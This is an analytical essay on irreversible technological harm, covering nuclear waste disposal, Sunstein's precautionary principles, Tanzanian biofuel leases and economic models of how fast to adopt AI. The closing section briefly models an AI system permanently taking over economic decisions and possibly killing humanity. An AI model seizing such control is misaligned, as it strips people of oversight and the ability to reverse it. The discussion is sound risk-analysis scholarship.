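Even when a technology can be stopped, stopping it may be unwise, because a country that gives up one technology usually has to rely more on another, which may be worse. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives a projected death toll of zero from radiation at Three Mile Island, and attributes 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone to American coal-fired power stations.

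Drawing on his cases, Bergen advises governments to keep alternatives alive, avoid secrecy, let outsiders take part in decisions, and not leave nearly all the money and expertise with a technology's supporters. This advice suits technologies that a central authority controls. He doubts that it carries over easily to genetically modified seeds or nanoparticles, which no single body controls, and the same doubt applies to AI models that anyone can download.

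### Locked in before it worked

Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to make some later choices easier and others harder. When it is strong enough, it leads to lock-in, usually of something millions of people already use, like the QWERTY keyboard. Bergen argues that the American plan to bury high-level nuclear waste became locked in even though no repository for civilian waste had opened.

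In 1957 a committee of the National Research Council told the Atomic Energy Commission that deep burial, above all in salt, was a promising way to dispose of radioactive waste. The committee saw no need to plan for retrieving it. The commission concluded that the waste problem could be solved and concentrated on promoting reactors. It focused its disposal research on burial and did not look systematically at alternatives until the 1970s.

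By then burial had run into problems. In 1970 the commission chose a disused salt mine near Lyons, Kansas, as its first full-scale site. It gave up two years later, partly because of old oil and gas boreholes nearby and because nobody could fully explain where some of the water was going. The commission also proposed surface stores from which it could retrieve the waste. Opponents, including the Environmental Protection Agency, feared that these would become cheap permanent dumps, and officials abandoned the idea in 1975. Researchers also considered putting the waste under the seabed, beneath ice sheets or in space.

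Setbacks to reprocessing then made burial more dominant. The industry had expected to reprocess its spent fuel, extracting the uranium and plutonium for reuse. But one commercial reprocessing plant closed, another never worked properly and a third never opened. In 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing because he feared the spread of nuclear weapons. The country now had to dispose of whole spent fuel, which stays hazardous for about 200,000 years, compared with about 5,000 for the waste left after reprocessing. This made disposal both harder and more urgent, and burial was the method officials knew best.

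In 1982 Congress committed the United States to burying its nuclear waste and set 1998 as the date for opening repositories. In 1987 it narrowed the search to Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Obama administration gave up on Yucca Mountain in 2011, after decades of technical and political difficulty, but burial remained the preferred solution. By then, laws, research programmes and careers had formed around a technology that was still mostly at the planning stage.

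Officials may have stayed with burial because it was the best idea available, and Bergen accepts that nobody can prove what they would have done if a better one had existed. But he argues that alternatives were lacking partly because officials had committed to burial, and the money and attention spent on it were not available for anything else. He adds that burial looked best because officials had put safety and containment first. If they had cared more about letting later generations use the spent fuel, they would probably have chosen differently.

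This is good evidence that switching would have been difficult, but weaker evidence that it would have been an improvement. Most countries with nuclear power also prefer burial, which could be a shared mistake or the most sensible option. A technology can be locked in and still be the right choice. The danger of lock-in is that no alternative would be ready if the choice turned out to be wrong.

### Four ways of undoing harm

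If a leaking drum of solvent poisons a village pond, nobody can go back in time to undo the harm. Bergen therefore ranks four practical substitutes by how closely they resemble going back in time.

1. Remediation means removing the source of the problem and letting the system recover largely through its own processes. The village takes away the drum, and bacteria break down the solvent left in the water.
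2. Reconstruction also removes the source, but people have to rebuild what was lost. The village digs out the poisoned mud and restocks the pond with fish.
3. Containment leaves the source where it is and protects people from it. The village seals the drum in concrete and fences off the pond.
4. Compensation means paying the victims when even containment is impossible.

Bergen thinks designers should go down this list in order and use containment or compensation only for what the first two cannot fix. They also have to plan early, because once the village has sealed the drum in concrete, the drum will be much harder to remove if somebody invents a way to neutralise the solvent.

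Burying nuclear waste is containment. The waste eventually loses its radioactivity, but Bergen doesn't count this as remediation because it takes far longer than any human institution has lasted. Partitioning and transmutation would separate the longest-lived elements from the waste and turn them into shorter-lived ones. In theory, this could reduce the hazardous period to between 500 and 1,000 years. Some waste would still need to be contained, but less than now.

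The ranking measures how much of the harm people undo, not how safe they are. Bergen grants that perfect containment would be as safe as reconstruction. For the villagers, a reliable concrete seal might be better than a botched attempt to dig out the drum.

### Nuclear waste that can be taken back

Regulators have tried to make burial less final. In 2011 the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, whose work Bergen reviews, defined reversibility as the ability in principle to change or reverse decisions while a repository is being built and filled in stages. It defined retrievability as the ability in principle to recover the waste once it is underground. Both decline as operators seal the tunnels, and they effectively end when the repository closes, perhaps 100 years after the first waste goes in.

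The agency gave several reasons for wanting them. Spent fuel might become a useful source of energy, and scientists might find a way to make the waste less harmful. Engineers could intervene if a repository performed worse than expected, and the public might accept a repository more readily if decisions about it were not final.

Bergen, following the sociologist Yannick Barthe, points out that most of these reasons get stronger with time, while the waste gets harder to retrieve. New ways to use or neutralise the waste may take a long time to develop, and the further ahead engineers look, the less certain they can be that the repository will hold. The option to retrieve the waste may therefore expire before anyone knows enough to use it.

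The agency answers that the purpose of a repository is "passive safety", meaning that the waste stays safe without anyone looking after it, and that retrievability was never the purpose. A repository that people can still enter needs staff, maintenance and a stable government, and nobody can promise those for thousands of years. Keeping the option of retrieval open therefore reduces safety as well as costing money.

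French law requires this compromise. Reversibility entered the law on radioactive waste in 1991, according to the research centre CEPN, and parliament strengthened it in 2006. The 2006 law made deep disposal the reference solution for the most dangerous waste and, as a document from the Assemblée nationale explains, required it to be reversible for at least 100 years. The aim was to leave later generations choices, including whether to recover the waste. The law also barred the government from authorising a repository unless it guaranteed reversibility under conditions that parliament would set in a later law.

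During the 2006 debate, the government explained in the Assemblée nationale's *Sous-amendement n° 231* that storage is temporary, so somebody has to take the waste out after a fixed period. With reversible disposal, later generations may take the waste out but don't have to.

The French Parliament defined reversibility in 2016. An early draft, printed in a committee report of the Sénat, the upper house, described it as the capacity of successive generations to go back on earlier decisions. The text that the Assemblée nationale adopted defines it as their capacity either to continue building and operating the repository in stages or to reassess earlier choices and change how they manage the waste. The operator must build gradually, with an adaptable design and flexible operation, so that it can take account of new technology and changes in the amount or type of waste.

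The final wording is looser than the draft because it counts the ability to continue a project as part of reversibility, and people can continue almost any project. The requirement also covers only a century, which is 2% of the roughly 5,000 years for which reprocessed waste stays hazardous.

Environmental groups complained to France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel (2023), that the law did not guarantee reversibility beyond 100 years. The court let the law stand. A group at the Université de Pau et des Pays de l'Adour (2026) has since argued that judges may have no objective criteria for deciding whether a repository is reversible, which would make the reversibility requirement almost impossible to enforce in court. The group suggests that the court reviewed the law only lightly because it found the science hard to assess.

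The requirement may soon be tested in practice. In January 2023, the French waste agency applied for permission to build a deep repository called Cigéo. The nuclear safety authority adopted its opinion on the application shortly before the Assemblée nationale held a hearing on it during the 2025–26 session.

### Why nobody should want complete reversibility

Bergen describes three dilemmas for anyone who wants reversible technology. In one, which he calls the "reversibility paradox", making damage easier to undo can make a technology harder to stop. Transmutation would deal with nuclear waste more thoroughly than burial does, but it needs expensive plants and complicated infrastructure. Once a country had paid for them, it might find transmutation at least as hard to abandon as burial. Other kinds of repair could have the same effect. A city that builds a costly treatment plant to clean up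 a factory's pollution has a new reason to keep the factory open.

Technologies have to be fairly stable to work at all. A railway needs a fixed gauge, trained staff and passengers who expect the trains to run next year. Each of these makes the railway more useful but harder to replace. If people can drop a technology at any moment without loss, probably nobody relies on it.

The third dilemma is ethical. Bergen takes it from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that our responsibility to other people has no limit. We need technology to help them, but any technology will fail some of them, so it should remain open to change when they object. More openness may mean less help for the people it already serves. Levinas offers no way to calculate the right balance, and Bergen concludes that complete reversibility is neither feasible nor desirable.

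### Reversibility as a value in its own right

The German philosopher Klaus Kornwachs wants reversibility to be a standard criterion in technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely consequences. In *Is this technology or can it be thrown away?* (2021), he defines reversible technologies as those that people can switch off, dismantle and, if necessary, replace. The German Association of Engineers lists eight values for assessing technology, including safety, health, prosperity and the environment. STIAS's *Philosophy meets technology* (2022), a report on a seminar he gave in South Africa, describes his proposal to add reversibility to the list.

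Kornwachs distinguishes several degrees of reversibility. A technology is fully reversible if a better one can replace it, and strongly reversible if people can shut it down without much disturbance because another method already works alongside it. Nuclear power and genetically modified organisms have low reversibility because nobody can phase them out immediately. On this view, reversibility depends partly on the available alternatives. A country can give up one source of energy quickly only if it has expanded another in time, and Kornwachs thinks the late expansion of renewables was probably one cause of Europe's energy crisis.

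Adding reversibility to the list of criteria would make assessors ask about replacement and dismantling at the design stage, when Collingridge thought change was easiest. It could also lead to double counting, because people want to shut a technology down partly to protect health and the environment, which are already on the list.

Kornwachs's degrees are also better at measuring how easily people can replace a technology than what it leaves behind. A country with plenty of wind and solar power could close its last coal-fired power station with little disruption. That would make coal strongly reversible on his scale, even though the carbon dioxide the station had emitted would still be in the atmosphere.

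## Should irreversible harm count for more than reversible harm of the same size?

The two main examples in Sunstein's analysis of irreversible harm are carbon dioxide that stays in the atmosphere after the power station that emitted it is gone, and a species that has died out. He thinks people object to these losses for different reasons, only one of which concerns keeping options open.

Climate change fits an economic conception of irreversibility. Greenhouse gases accumulate, so their concentration can keep rising even while yearly emissions fall. The projections Sunstein used in 2008 put warming by 2100 at between 1.8 and 4.0°C, with far worse effects at the top of that range. A government that waits to find out how bad the warming will be may lose the cheaper ways of limiting it. Sunstein borrows Judge Richard Posner's argument that modest emissions cuts buy an option to slow or stop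 warming later at a lower cost. He calls the extra spending an "irreversibility premium".

On this view, an irreversible harm need not be any worse than a reversible one once it has happened. It gets extra weight only because avoiding it preserves the chance to act on better information later.

Extinction fits an ethical conception of irreversibility. If tigers died out, an economist could add up what people would have paid to see them or just to know that they existed. Sunstein argues that this sum would miss part of the objection to losing them, because people don't value tigers in the way they value money, and nothing else can take a tiger's place. He calls such goods incommensurable. Similarly, someone who values a wild river for its origins and history would not accept an artificial channel carrying the same water.

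Something can be incommensurable without being infinitely valuable. People who love tigers will pay only a limited amount to save them, and parents take some but not all possible precautions for their children. So the ethical conception doesn't yield a premium or a formula. Sunstein offers it as a way of thinking that stops officials from dismissing a unique loss as one more cost.

The ethical conception applies only when a loss is both permanent and without a substitute, and a loss can be one without the other. If a museum lends out its only Vermeer for a year, its visitors lose something unique, but they get it back. If a city scraps an old bus shelter, the loss is permanent, but a new shelter will keep the rain off just as well.

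### What the law requires

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change repeats the Rio Declaration's rule about scientific uncertainty in nearly the same words. It adds that climate policies should bring global benefits at the lowest possible cost.

Neither text says that governments should give irreversible harm extra weight. Both rule out one excuse for delay when there is a threat of "serious or irreversible" damage, which includes serious damage that can be reversed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts Rio with the stronger Wingspread statement, which a group of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists drew up in 1998. That statement doesn't mention irreversibility. It calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

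In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act, as Sunstein quoted it in 2008, required federal agencies to discuss "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed action would involve. An agency planning a road through a pristine area, for example, had to describe the effects before committing itself, but the act did not stop it from building the road once it had done so properly.

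The timing matters because people get attached to projects. In a 1989 case, appeals court judge Stephen Breyer reasoned that officials are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than to cancel one they have barely started. A late report may therefore change nothing, even if the project would still be physically easy to demolish. Breyer thought judges should consider this risk when deciding whether to halt a project temporarily. In 1987, the Supreme Court had refused to presume that environmental harm is irreparable, though it accepted that such harm is often permanent and that money can seldom make up for it.

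### Sunstein's principle

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) turns the economic conception into a rule, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, regulators who lack information about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should buy an option to prevent it later. The paper's separate principle for catastrophic harms calls for special precautions against the worst case. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2010) applies the two conceptions to public health and medicine. A patient who delays an organ removal until test results arrive keeps the same kind of option open.

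The 2008 paper adds that the burden of keeping an option open may fall on the people least able to bear it. Some risks of genetic engineering are irreversible, for instance, but poor countries may stand to gain the most from it. Flexibility can also be harmful. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. Similarly, a regulator that expects heavy lobbying may do better to make a commitment it can't easily withdraw. Sunstein calls this reason for choosing the less reversible course "precommitment value", and he gives no general method for weighing it against option value.

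### The villagers who could not go back

The plantation company that filled in a village's swamp was Sun Biofuels, a British firm. *Irreversible Social Change* (Pols and Romijn, 2013) describes how it leased almost 2,000 hectares in Tanzania's Kisarawe district to grow jatropha, a shrub with oily seeds. Without the swamp, villagers who had lived 15 to 30 minutes from water had to walk up to 10 kilometres for it. Plantation wages did not cover the food they had once produced for themselves, and a full-time job left no time to farm. The plantation also enclosed an ancestral graveyard, which the company closed to the public for some years.

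Further south, in Kilwa, villagers gave up about 34,500 hectares to a Dutch company, Bioshape, for $12 a hectare on a 99-year lease. They didn't know the land would go to the central government when the lease ended. Both companies went bankrupt and the new jobs disappeared, but Pols and Romijn found no legal procedure by which the villagers could get their land back. Biofuel production had stopped, which is half of what Bergen means by reversibility, but nobody had undone the damage.

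Pols and Romijn define irreversible change in much the same way as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone: its effects last, it cannot be undone, and what is lost cannot be replaced. But Pols and Romijn judge all three conditions from the position of a particular party. The effects need only last as long as that party does, and a loss counts as irreplaceable if the party has reason to think it is. For example, a 99-year lease may be reversible for Tanzania but not for a farmer who is 40 when it begins.

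They also distinguish replacing a loss from compensating for it. A loaf of bread might compensate a thirsty person for a lost glass of water, but it would not replace the water. Sun Biofuels promised the villagers a better maternity clinic, which never materialised. Even if it had, it would not have replaced the honey, game and medicinal plants that people had got from the land.

Pols and Romijn explain why permanence matters morally by drawing on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges people's lives by what they are able to do and be. An irreversible harm permanently removes some of the ways a person or community can live well, or survive at all. It may also make later harms harder to reverse. For example, a village that has lost its dry-season water may never recover from a drought it would once have got through. Pols and Romijn accept that more options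 are not always better, so somebody still has to judge which ones are worth protecting.

They then adapt a rule from conservation economics called the safe minimum standard. Its inventors had in mind resources that renew themselves until they fall below some threshold, such as a herd that becomes too small to recover. In the version that Pols and Romijn take from the economist Richard Bishop, a project may go ahead only if

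A − B > X

A is the project's expected economic benefit, leaving out its environmental effects. The rule makes sense only if B is the known value of what the project would destroy, though Pols and Romijn label it the cost of preservation. X is a margin for value that nobody has recognised yet, such as a medicine in an unstudied plant. Ideally, X would equal that value multiplied by the probability of losing it. Since nobody knows the probability, society has to choose X, partly on ethical grounds.

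Suppose a plantation is worth 100 and would destroy woodland worth 70. It passes an ordinary cost-benefit test because the net gain is 30. If society has set X at 40, it fails the safe minimum standard because the gain is less than X. X is the extra weight given to irreversible loss, and the formula doesn't determine how large it should be.

For social harms, Pols and Romijn propose that a government should not adopt a policy it expects to irreversibly harm a group, unless the society the group belongs to judges that it would lose too much by forgoing the policy. This exception is a serious weakness. If "society" means the whole country, a majority that wants export earnings can decide that it would lose too much by sparing one village, even though the rule is supposed to protect such villages. Pols and Romijn admit that the protection depends on policymakers being willing to enforce it.

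Their practical advice is better, because it is meant to make the harm reversible. Tanzania could have granted shorter leases, as it began to do in 2012. It could have required the companies to plan for their own failure and to keep water points and graves accessible, or let the villagers keep their land rights and become co-owners of the plantations.

The case shows that the losses lasted, but not how much of the wrong was due to their being permanent. Pols and Romijn report that Sun Biofuels gave villagers who could not read and did not know their rights an exaggerated picture of the benefits. That would have been wrong even if the lease had run for only five years.

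### Choosing the least bad worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a different precautionary principle in 2006, based on the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is usually too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option yields 7 or 6 and the other yields 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would pick the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

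Gardiner therefore restricts the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that are unacceptable.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

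Buying insurance fits the conditions well. A homeowner cares little about the premium she would save and cannot accept losing her house.

A self-sustaining gene drive might meet the first condition, and it would meet the fourth if biologists could describe a credible way for it to do serious damage. It fails the second, because people in a country with malaria care a great deal about getting rid of the disease. The cautious option does not guarantee an acceptable minimum either, since it leaves malaria in place.

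A minor technology that meets Gardiner's conditions is easier to imagine. Suppose a company invents a slightly cheaper propellant for spray cans, and chemists find a plausible way it could destroy the ozone layer but cannot say how likely that is. Hardly anyone would miss the savings, so Gardiner's principle would keep the propellant off the market. Transformative technologies will usually fail the second condition, because they change so much of life partly by offering things people badly want.

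The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the second condition in a way that would avoid this. On his reading, a technology can meet the condition even if the gains are large, provided the worst outcome is so bad that no gain could outweigh it. This returns to Sunstein's idea of incommensurable losses, so we would still have to decide which losses count as incommensurable.

None of the four conditions in Gardiner's principle concerns irreversibility. A permanent loss and a famine that ends after two years may both be unacceptable, and the principle treats them alike.

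*There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that the precautionary principle captures our intuitions about caution, and argues that a handful of different practices from navigation capture them better. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk-avoidance, or giving bad outcomes extra weight, supports precaution better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does. If so, Gardiner's first condition may matter less than he thought, since people can be risk-avoidant even when they know the odds. Risk-avoidance also allows for rules that give the worst case more weight without ignoring other outcomes.

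### When both choices are irreversible

Precautions have irreversible costs too, as the OECD's example of spending on emissions cuts showed, and they can also do lasting damage. A country that replaces coal with nuclear power emits less carbon dioxide but produces more radioactive waste. Sunstein concludes that regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". A rule that they avoid every irreversible harm would be useless, because it would forbid both releasing a gene drive, which might permanently damage an ecosystem, and holding it back while people die of malaria.

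American courts have faced the same difficulty. An order barring loggers from a forest road would normally protect the forest, but if it also prevented them from removing diseased trees, the infection could spread through the national forests. The courts made an exception for such cases even when they otherwise favoured halting projects.

Two cautious rules can also lead to opposite choices. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. In every case, the chemical will harm animals that drink from the lake. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. The worst result of adding the chemical is −17 and the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours doing nothing. But doing nothing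 could turn out 7 points worse than adding the chemical, while adding it could turn out at most 5 points worse than doing nothing. Minimising the largest possible regret therefore favours treating the lake.

Sunstein responds by giving up any automatic preference for precaution. Regulators have to estimate how large and likely the irreversible losses are on each side. He did this informally for climate change and judged that the losses from warming justified irreversible spending on emissions cuts.

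Others reply that the objection does not apply to most versions of the precautionary principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall argues that it works only if every risk, however small, triggers the principle and the dangers of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions apply only to severe threats, and the dangers are rarely so close to equal. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk* describes a narrower version, by Rupert Read and colleagues, in which precaution can settle a question only if the possible harm is systemic and total. Few precautions threaten that kind of harm themselves, so this version would seldom forbid both acting and not acting.

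These replies keep the principle from paralysis, but under Sunstein's it adds little to a cost-benefit analysis that already includes option value. His ethical conception can still help when only one of the options risks losing something irreplaceable. Money spent on a precaution may be gone for good, but society can earn more, whereas it cannot replace an extinct species of tiger. This doesn't help with the gene drive, because human lives are at stake as well as an ecosystem.

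### Is any weight left over?

Sunstein considers the possibility that irreversibility is only an "amplifier" of how serious a harm is. There is a good argument for this view. Suppose two dams flood identical valleys. Engineers could remove the first dam, but everyone knows they never will. The second is impossible to remove. Both valleys stay flooded for equally long, and the same number of people lose their homes. The option to remove the first dam has no value because nobody will ever use it, so it is hard to see what makes the second flood worse.

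Permanence also makes good changes, such as the eradication of malaria, more valuable. If irreversibility were bad in itself, the permanence of eradication would count slightly against it, which seems absurd.

The displaced families might see a difference between the two dams. People who live beside the first can still campaign for its removal, and they may value being able to, even if they will never win. Pols and Romijn's use of the capability approach supports them, since it counts what people are able to do as well as what happens to them. Losing the ability to campaign is a real loss, but it is part of the harm the second dam does to its neighbours, so a full account of how severe that harm is would already include it. The uniqueness of a species should also be counted as part of the severity of a harm.

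In practice, assessments of severity rarely include every loss. Pols and Romijn argue that policymakers systematically undervalue social and cultural losses because they are hard to measure, and a valuation of farmland would leave out something like the graveyard at Kisarawe. This is a good reason to examine irreversible harms separately and to ask the people affected what they could not replace, but it does not justify a general multiplier. If an assessor has already counted the longer walk for water, for the villagers and later generations, increasing the total because nobody can restore the swamp would count the same harm twice.

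## How fast should a technology be adopted if its harms may be permanent?

The ministry in the two-period example could only release the gene drive or wait. A government has more options with a technology such as generative AI, which people can use in some parts of the economy before others. It could allow AI in translation this year and in hospitals ten years later. How fast it should allow adoption depends largely on whether people can learn about the harms by waiting or only by using the technology.

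### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in the working paper *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that waiting is enough to learn whether a new technology is harmful. Each sector of their model economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, such as spreading disinformation or helping cyberattackers. If it does, a "disaster" occurs, and every sector using the technology begins to suffer yearly damage in proportion to the technology's productivity. Those sectors then try to return to the old technology, but some can't. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which may be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that the chatbots harm students.

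At the start, nobody knows whether a disaster is coming. Let μ be the probability that one is, and λ the yearly rate at which it would then arrive. Each year without a disaster is good news, so μ falls:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

If μ starts at 20% and λ is 5%, μ falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and to about 3% after 40.

Let O and N be what a sector produces in a year with the old and the new technology, and D the yearly damage it would cause after a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman concentrate on cases where D is at least as large as N, so a sector that can switch back always should. A planner who wants the highest expected output, net of damage, should then move a sector to the new technology when

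N − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − gₒ) + (D − N) / (ρ − gₙ)]

The left-hand side is what the sector gains this year by switching. On the right, μλ is the chance of a disaster this year and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket is the cost of being trapped, in today's money. It includes the permanently lost output of the old technology, and the damage minus what the new technology still produces. The discount rate is ρ, and gₒ and gₙ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

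If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and so would the right-hand side. Each sector should then adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive, because irreversibility is the only reason to wait in this model.

### Why adoption starts slowly and then speeds up

Acemoglu and Lensman test the model with a discount rate of 4% and an old technology that grows at 2% a year. They assume that the two technologies start out equally productive and that, after a disaster, half the sectors using the new one would be unable to stop using it. Damage is uniformly distributed across sectors, from one to five times their output.

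Suppose the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and a sector is deciding in year 30 whether to switch to it. A disaster would do damage equal to twice the sector's output. If the old technology produces 1 that year, the new one produces about 1.20, so switching gains 0.20. The chance that a disaster strikes that year and traps the sector is about 0.13%. A trapped sector would lose about 136, so the expected loss is 0.18. This is less than the gain, so the sector should switch. If the damage would be three times the sector's output, the expected loss is 0.29, so the sector should wait.

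Adoption is gradual because the safest sectors should switch first, while the others wait for more evidence. It accelerates because the expected loss is proportional to μ. When μ halves, a sector can accept roughly twice as much net damage. In the later decades μ falls by nearly 5% a year, so the acceptable damage grows by a similar percentage, and each year's increase allows more sectors to switch than the last.

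Putting these numbers into the condition gives the following dates, along with those for a technology that grows at 3.8% a year:

| Growth of the new technology | First sectors switch | Half have switched | All have switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | year 18 | year 35 | year 43 |
| 3.8% a year | year 9 | year 48 | year 59 |

In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) call the optimal adoption path "typically convex", meaning that adoption usually accelerates. But if sectors differ in how much they gain from the technology, but not in how much damage it would do, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time.

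### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

The faster-growing technology should reach its first sectors earlier but takes 16 years longer to reach all sectors. In year 30, the sector whose damage would be twice its output gains 0.72 by switching to the faster technology, more than three times as much as with the slower one. But the loss from being trapped rises from about 136 to about 908, so the expected loss is 1.20. This exceeds the gain, so the sector should now wait.

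The cost rises so much because the damage grows with the technology. When damage grows at 3.8% a year and the planner discounts the future at 4%, damage a century away counts for almost as much as damage today. Most of the benefits also lie in the distant future, so a short delay loses little of them.

This result depends on the assumptions that the damage exceeds the technology's output and that it grows as the technology improves. In their *Online Appendix*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) drop the second assumption. Faster technological growth then calls for faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. Faster growth also speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output.

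Acemoglu and Lensman argue that damage from AI probably grows with its abilities, since a better system is more dangerous when misused. That is plausible for disinformation and cyberattacks. But better AI may also improve the defences against them. If so, damage would grow more slowly than output, and the case for delay would be weaker.

The dates are also sensitive to the discount rate, because the technology's growth rate of 3.8% is very close to the discount rate of 4%. If the technology grew faster than the discount rate, the total benefits would be infinite and the calculation would no longer work. The general argument for gradual adoption is therefore much stronger than the argument for taking 43 or 59 years.

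### Taxes, bans and the order of adoption

Left alone, firms in this model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrations, a firm's own damage is the square root of the damage to society. In a sector where the damage to society is three times output, firms therefore bear damage of only about 1.7 times output. The sector would already be using the slower technology in year 30, when it should still be waiting.

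A separate tax for each sector can correct this completely. The right tax is the expected present value of the damage that the firm ignores:

tax = μλη × (social damage − private damage) / (ρ − gₙ)

In this example the tax is about 12% of the firm's output in year 30, which is enough to make the firm wait. The tax eventually falls to zero if people learn about the risk faster than the technology grows. But to set the tax, the government would have to know the social and private damage in every sector.

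A single tax for all sectors needs less information, but it can only delay adoption, not change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. It can be fully effective only if the sectors that are most dangerous to society are also the most dangerous to the firms in them. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Platforms should therefore be among the last to adopt AI, but under a single tax they could be among the first.

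A temporary ban can correct the order in which sectors adopt a technology. Under what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, firms in low-damage sectors can choose freely, while the government bans the technology in the other sectors until a set date. If firms always bear less than the full damage, some version of this policy is better than leaving them alone. Combining it with a single tax is generally better than using either by itself.

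### Learning by use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how many sectors use the technology. They make this assumption mainly for simplicity, and concede that early adoption might increase the risk or help people learn about it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls their assumption "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. In his model, people can discover a harm only if they use AI, and the more they use it, the more likely they are to discover the harm.

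A planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals the fraction of full adoption chosen in the first, so adopting AI halfway gives a 50% chance and adopting it fully gives certainty.

In an invented example without discounting, suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, also does damage of 4 per period. A planner who could never learn whether AI is harmful would adopt it only if she thought the chance of harm was below 25%. Suppose she puts it at 28%.

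If she can reverse her decision, she should adopt AI fully at once. She expects to lose 0.12 in the first period, but she will then know whether AI is harmful. If it is safe, which has a 72% chance, she gains 1 in the second period, and if it is harmful, she stops using it. Her total expected gain is 0.60. Even if the chance of harm were 40%, she would not expect to lose by trying it.

If a decision-maker can't reverse her adoption of AI, adopting it fully has an expected loss of 0.24, because she couldn't act on what she learned. Her best choice is to adopt it about 43% of the way, then move to full adoption if no harm appears. If harm does appear, she is stuck at 43%. This plan has an expected value of only about 0.03, and if the chance of harm were 30%, she should not adopt AI at all.

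An optimistic planner should become more careful when adoption is irreversible. If she put the chance of harm at 20% and had no way to learn more, she would adopt AI fully. If she can learn by using it, she should start at about 67% adoption and hold back the rest in case AI proves harmful. The chance to learn also gives a pessimist a reason to try some AI when he would otherwise avoid it altogether.

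In Gans's model, if only real use can reveal a technology's harms, there is no reason to delay adoption when it is reversible. When adoption is irreversible, an optimist should delay part of it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's paper, therefore overstates the result when it concludes that there is "no reason to delay" if harm can be revealed only by real use.

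### Which kind of learning is realistic?

Gans was responding partly to an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. A pause is useful if researchers can discover the dangers without wide public use. Otherwise, it delays both the benefits and the discovery of the harms.

Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for medicines, building materials and other products that behave much the same outside the laboratory. The tests are less reliable when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour more widely once millions use it. A trial can also exaggerate a harm. Students may lose motivation when AI first makes their work hard to assess, but later benefit from personal tuition.

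Learning by use has a serious weakness when harms appear slowly. Gans's two-period model leaves this out because his planner learns of any harm from full adoption before she has to decide again. If a harm appears as slowly as it did in Collingridge's example of the car, early adoption increases dependence on the technology without producing evidence in time for the next decision.

When one country tries a technology, others can wait and learn from the results without taking the risk. Gans notes that this usually leads to too little learning. He leaves out the possibility that AI will concentrate economic and political power, because he doubts that regulators could solve that problem by learning.

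Governments can reduce the harm as well as learn about it. Gans suggests investing in social security, cyber-security and trusted records that nobody can alter. Such spending would make the harm from AI smaller, so trying AI would be less risky, but discovering a harm early would also be less valuable. He also favours funding several different AI designs, so that regulators have an alternative if the dominant one proves harmful.

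### When the possible harm is extinction

Nobody can learn from a harm that kills everyone. Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask in *The Economics of p(doom)* how large a risk of extinction a planner should accept in return for much faster economic growth. "P(doom)" is common shorthand for the probability that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity.

They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They think growth can explode only if such AI also takes over the main decisions in the economy, which people could not expect to take back. Without a takeover, consumption grows at 1.75% a year and AI poses no risk of extinction. With a takeover, consumption might grow at 30% a year, but everyone dies at once if the AI's goals conflict with human welfare.

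The planner values consumption C with the formula

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where θ is relative risk aversion, the coefficient that also decided Epstein's savings example. If θ is 1 or less, people's welfare can rise without limit as they get richer. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C.) If θ is above 1, welfare can never exceed 1/(θ − 1), so even unlimited wealth adds only a limited amount to it.

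Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5. With a discount rate of 3%, the highest risk of immediate extinction that the planner would accept is:

| Risk aversion (θ) | Growth after a takeover | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% a year | 9% |
| 1 | 30% a year | 45% |
| 1.5 | 5% a year | 0.11% |
| 1.5 | 30% a year | 0.28% |
| 2 | 30% a year | 0.001% |

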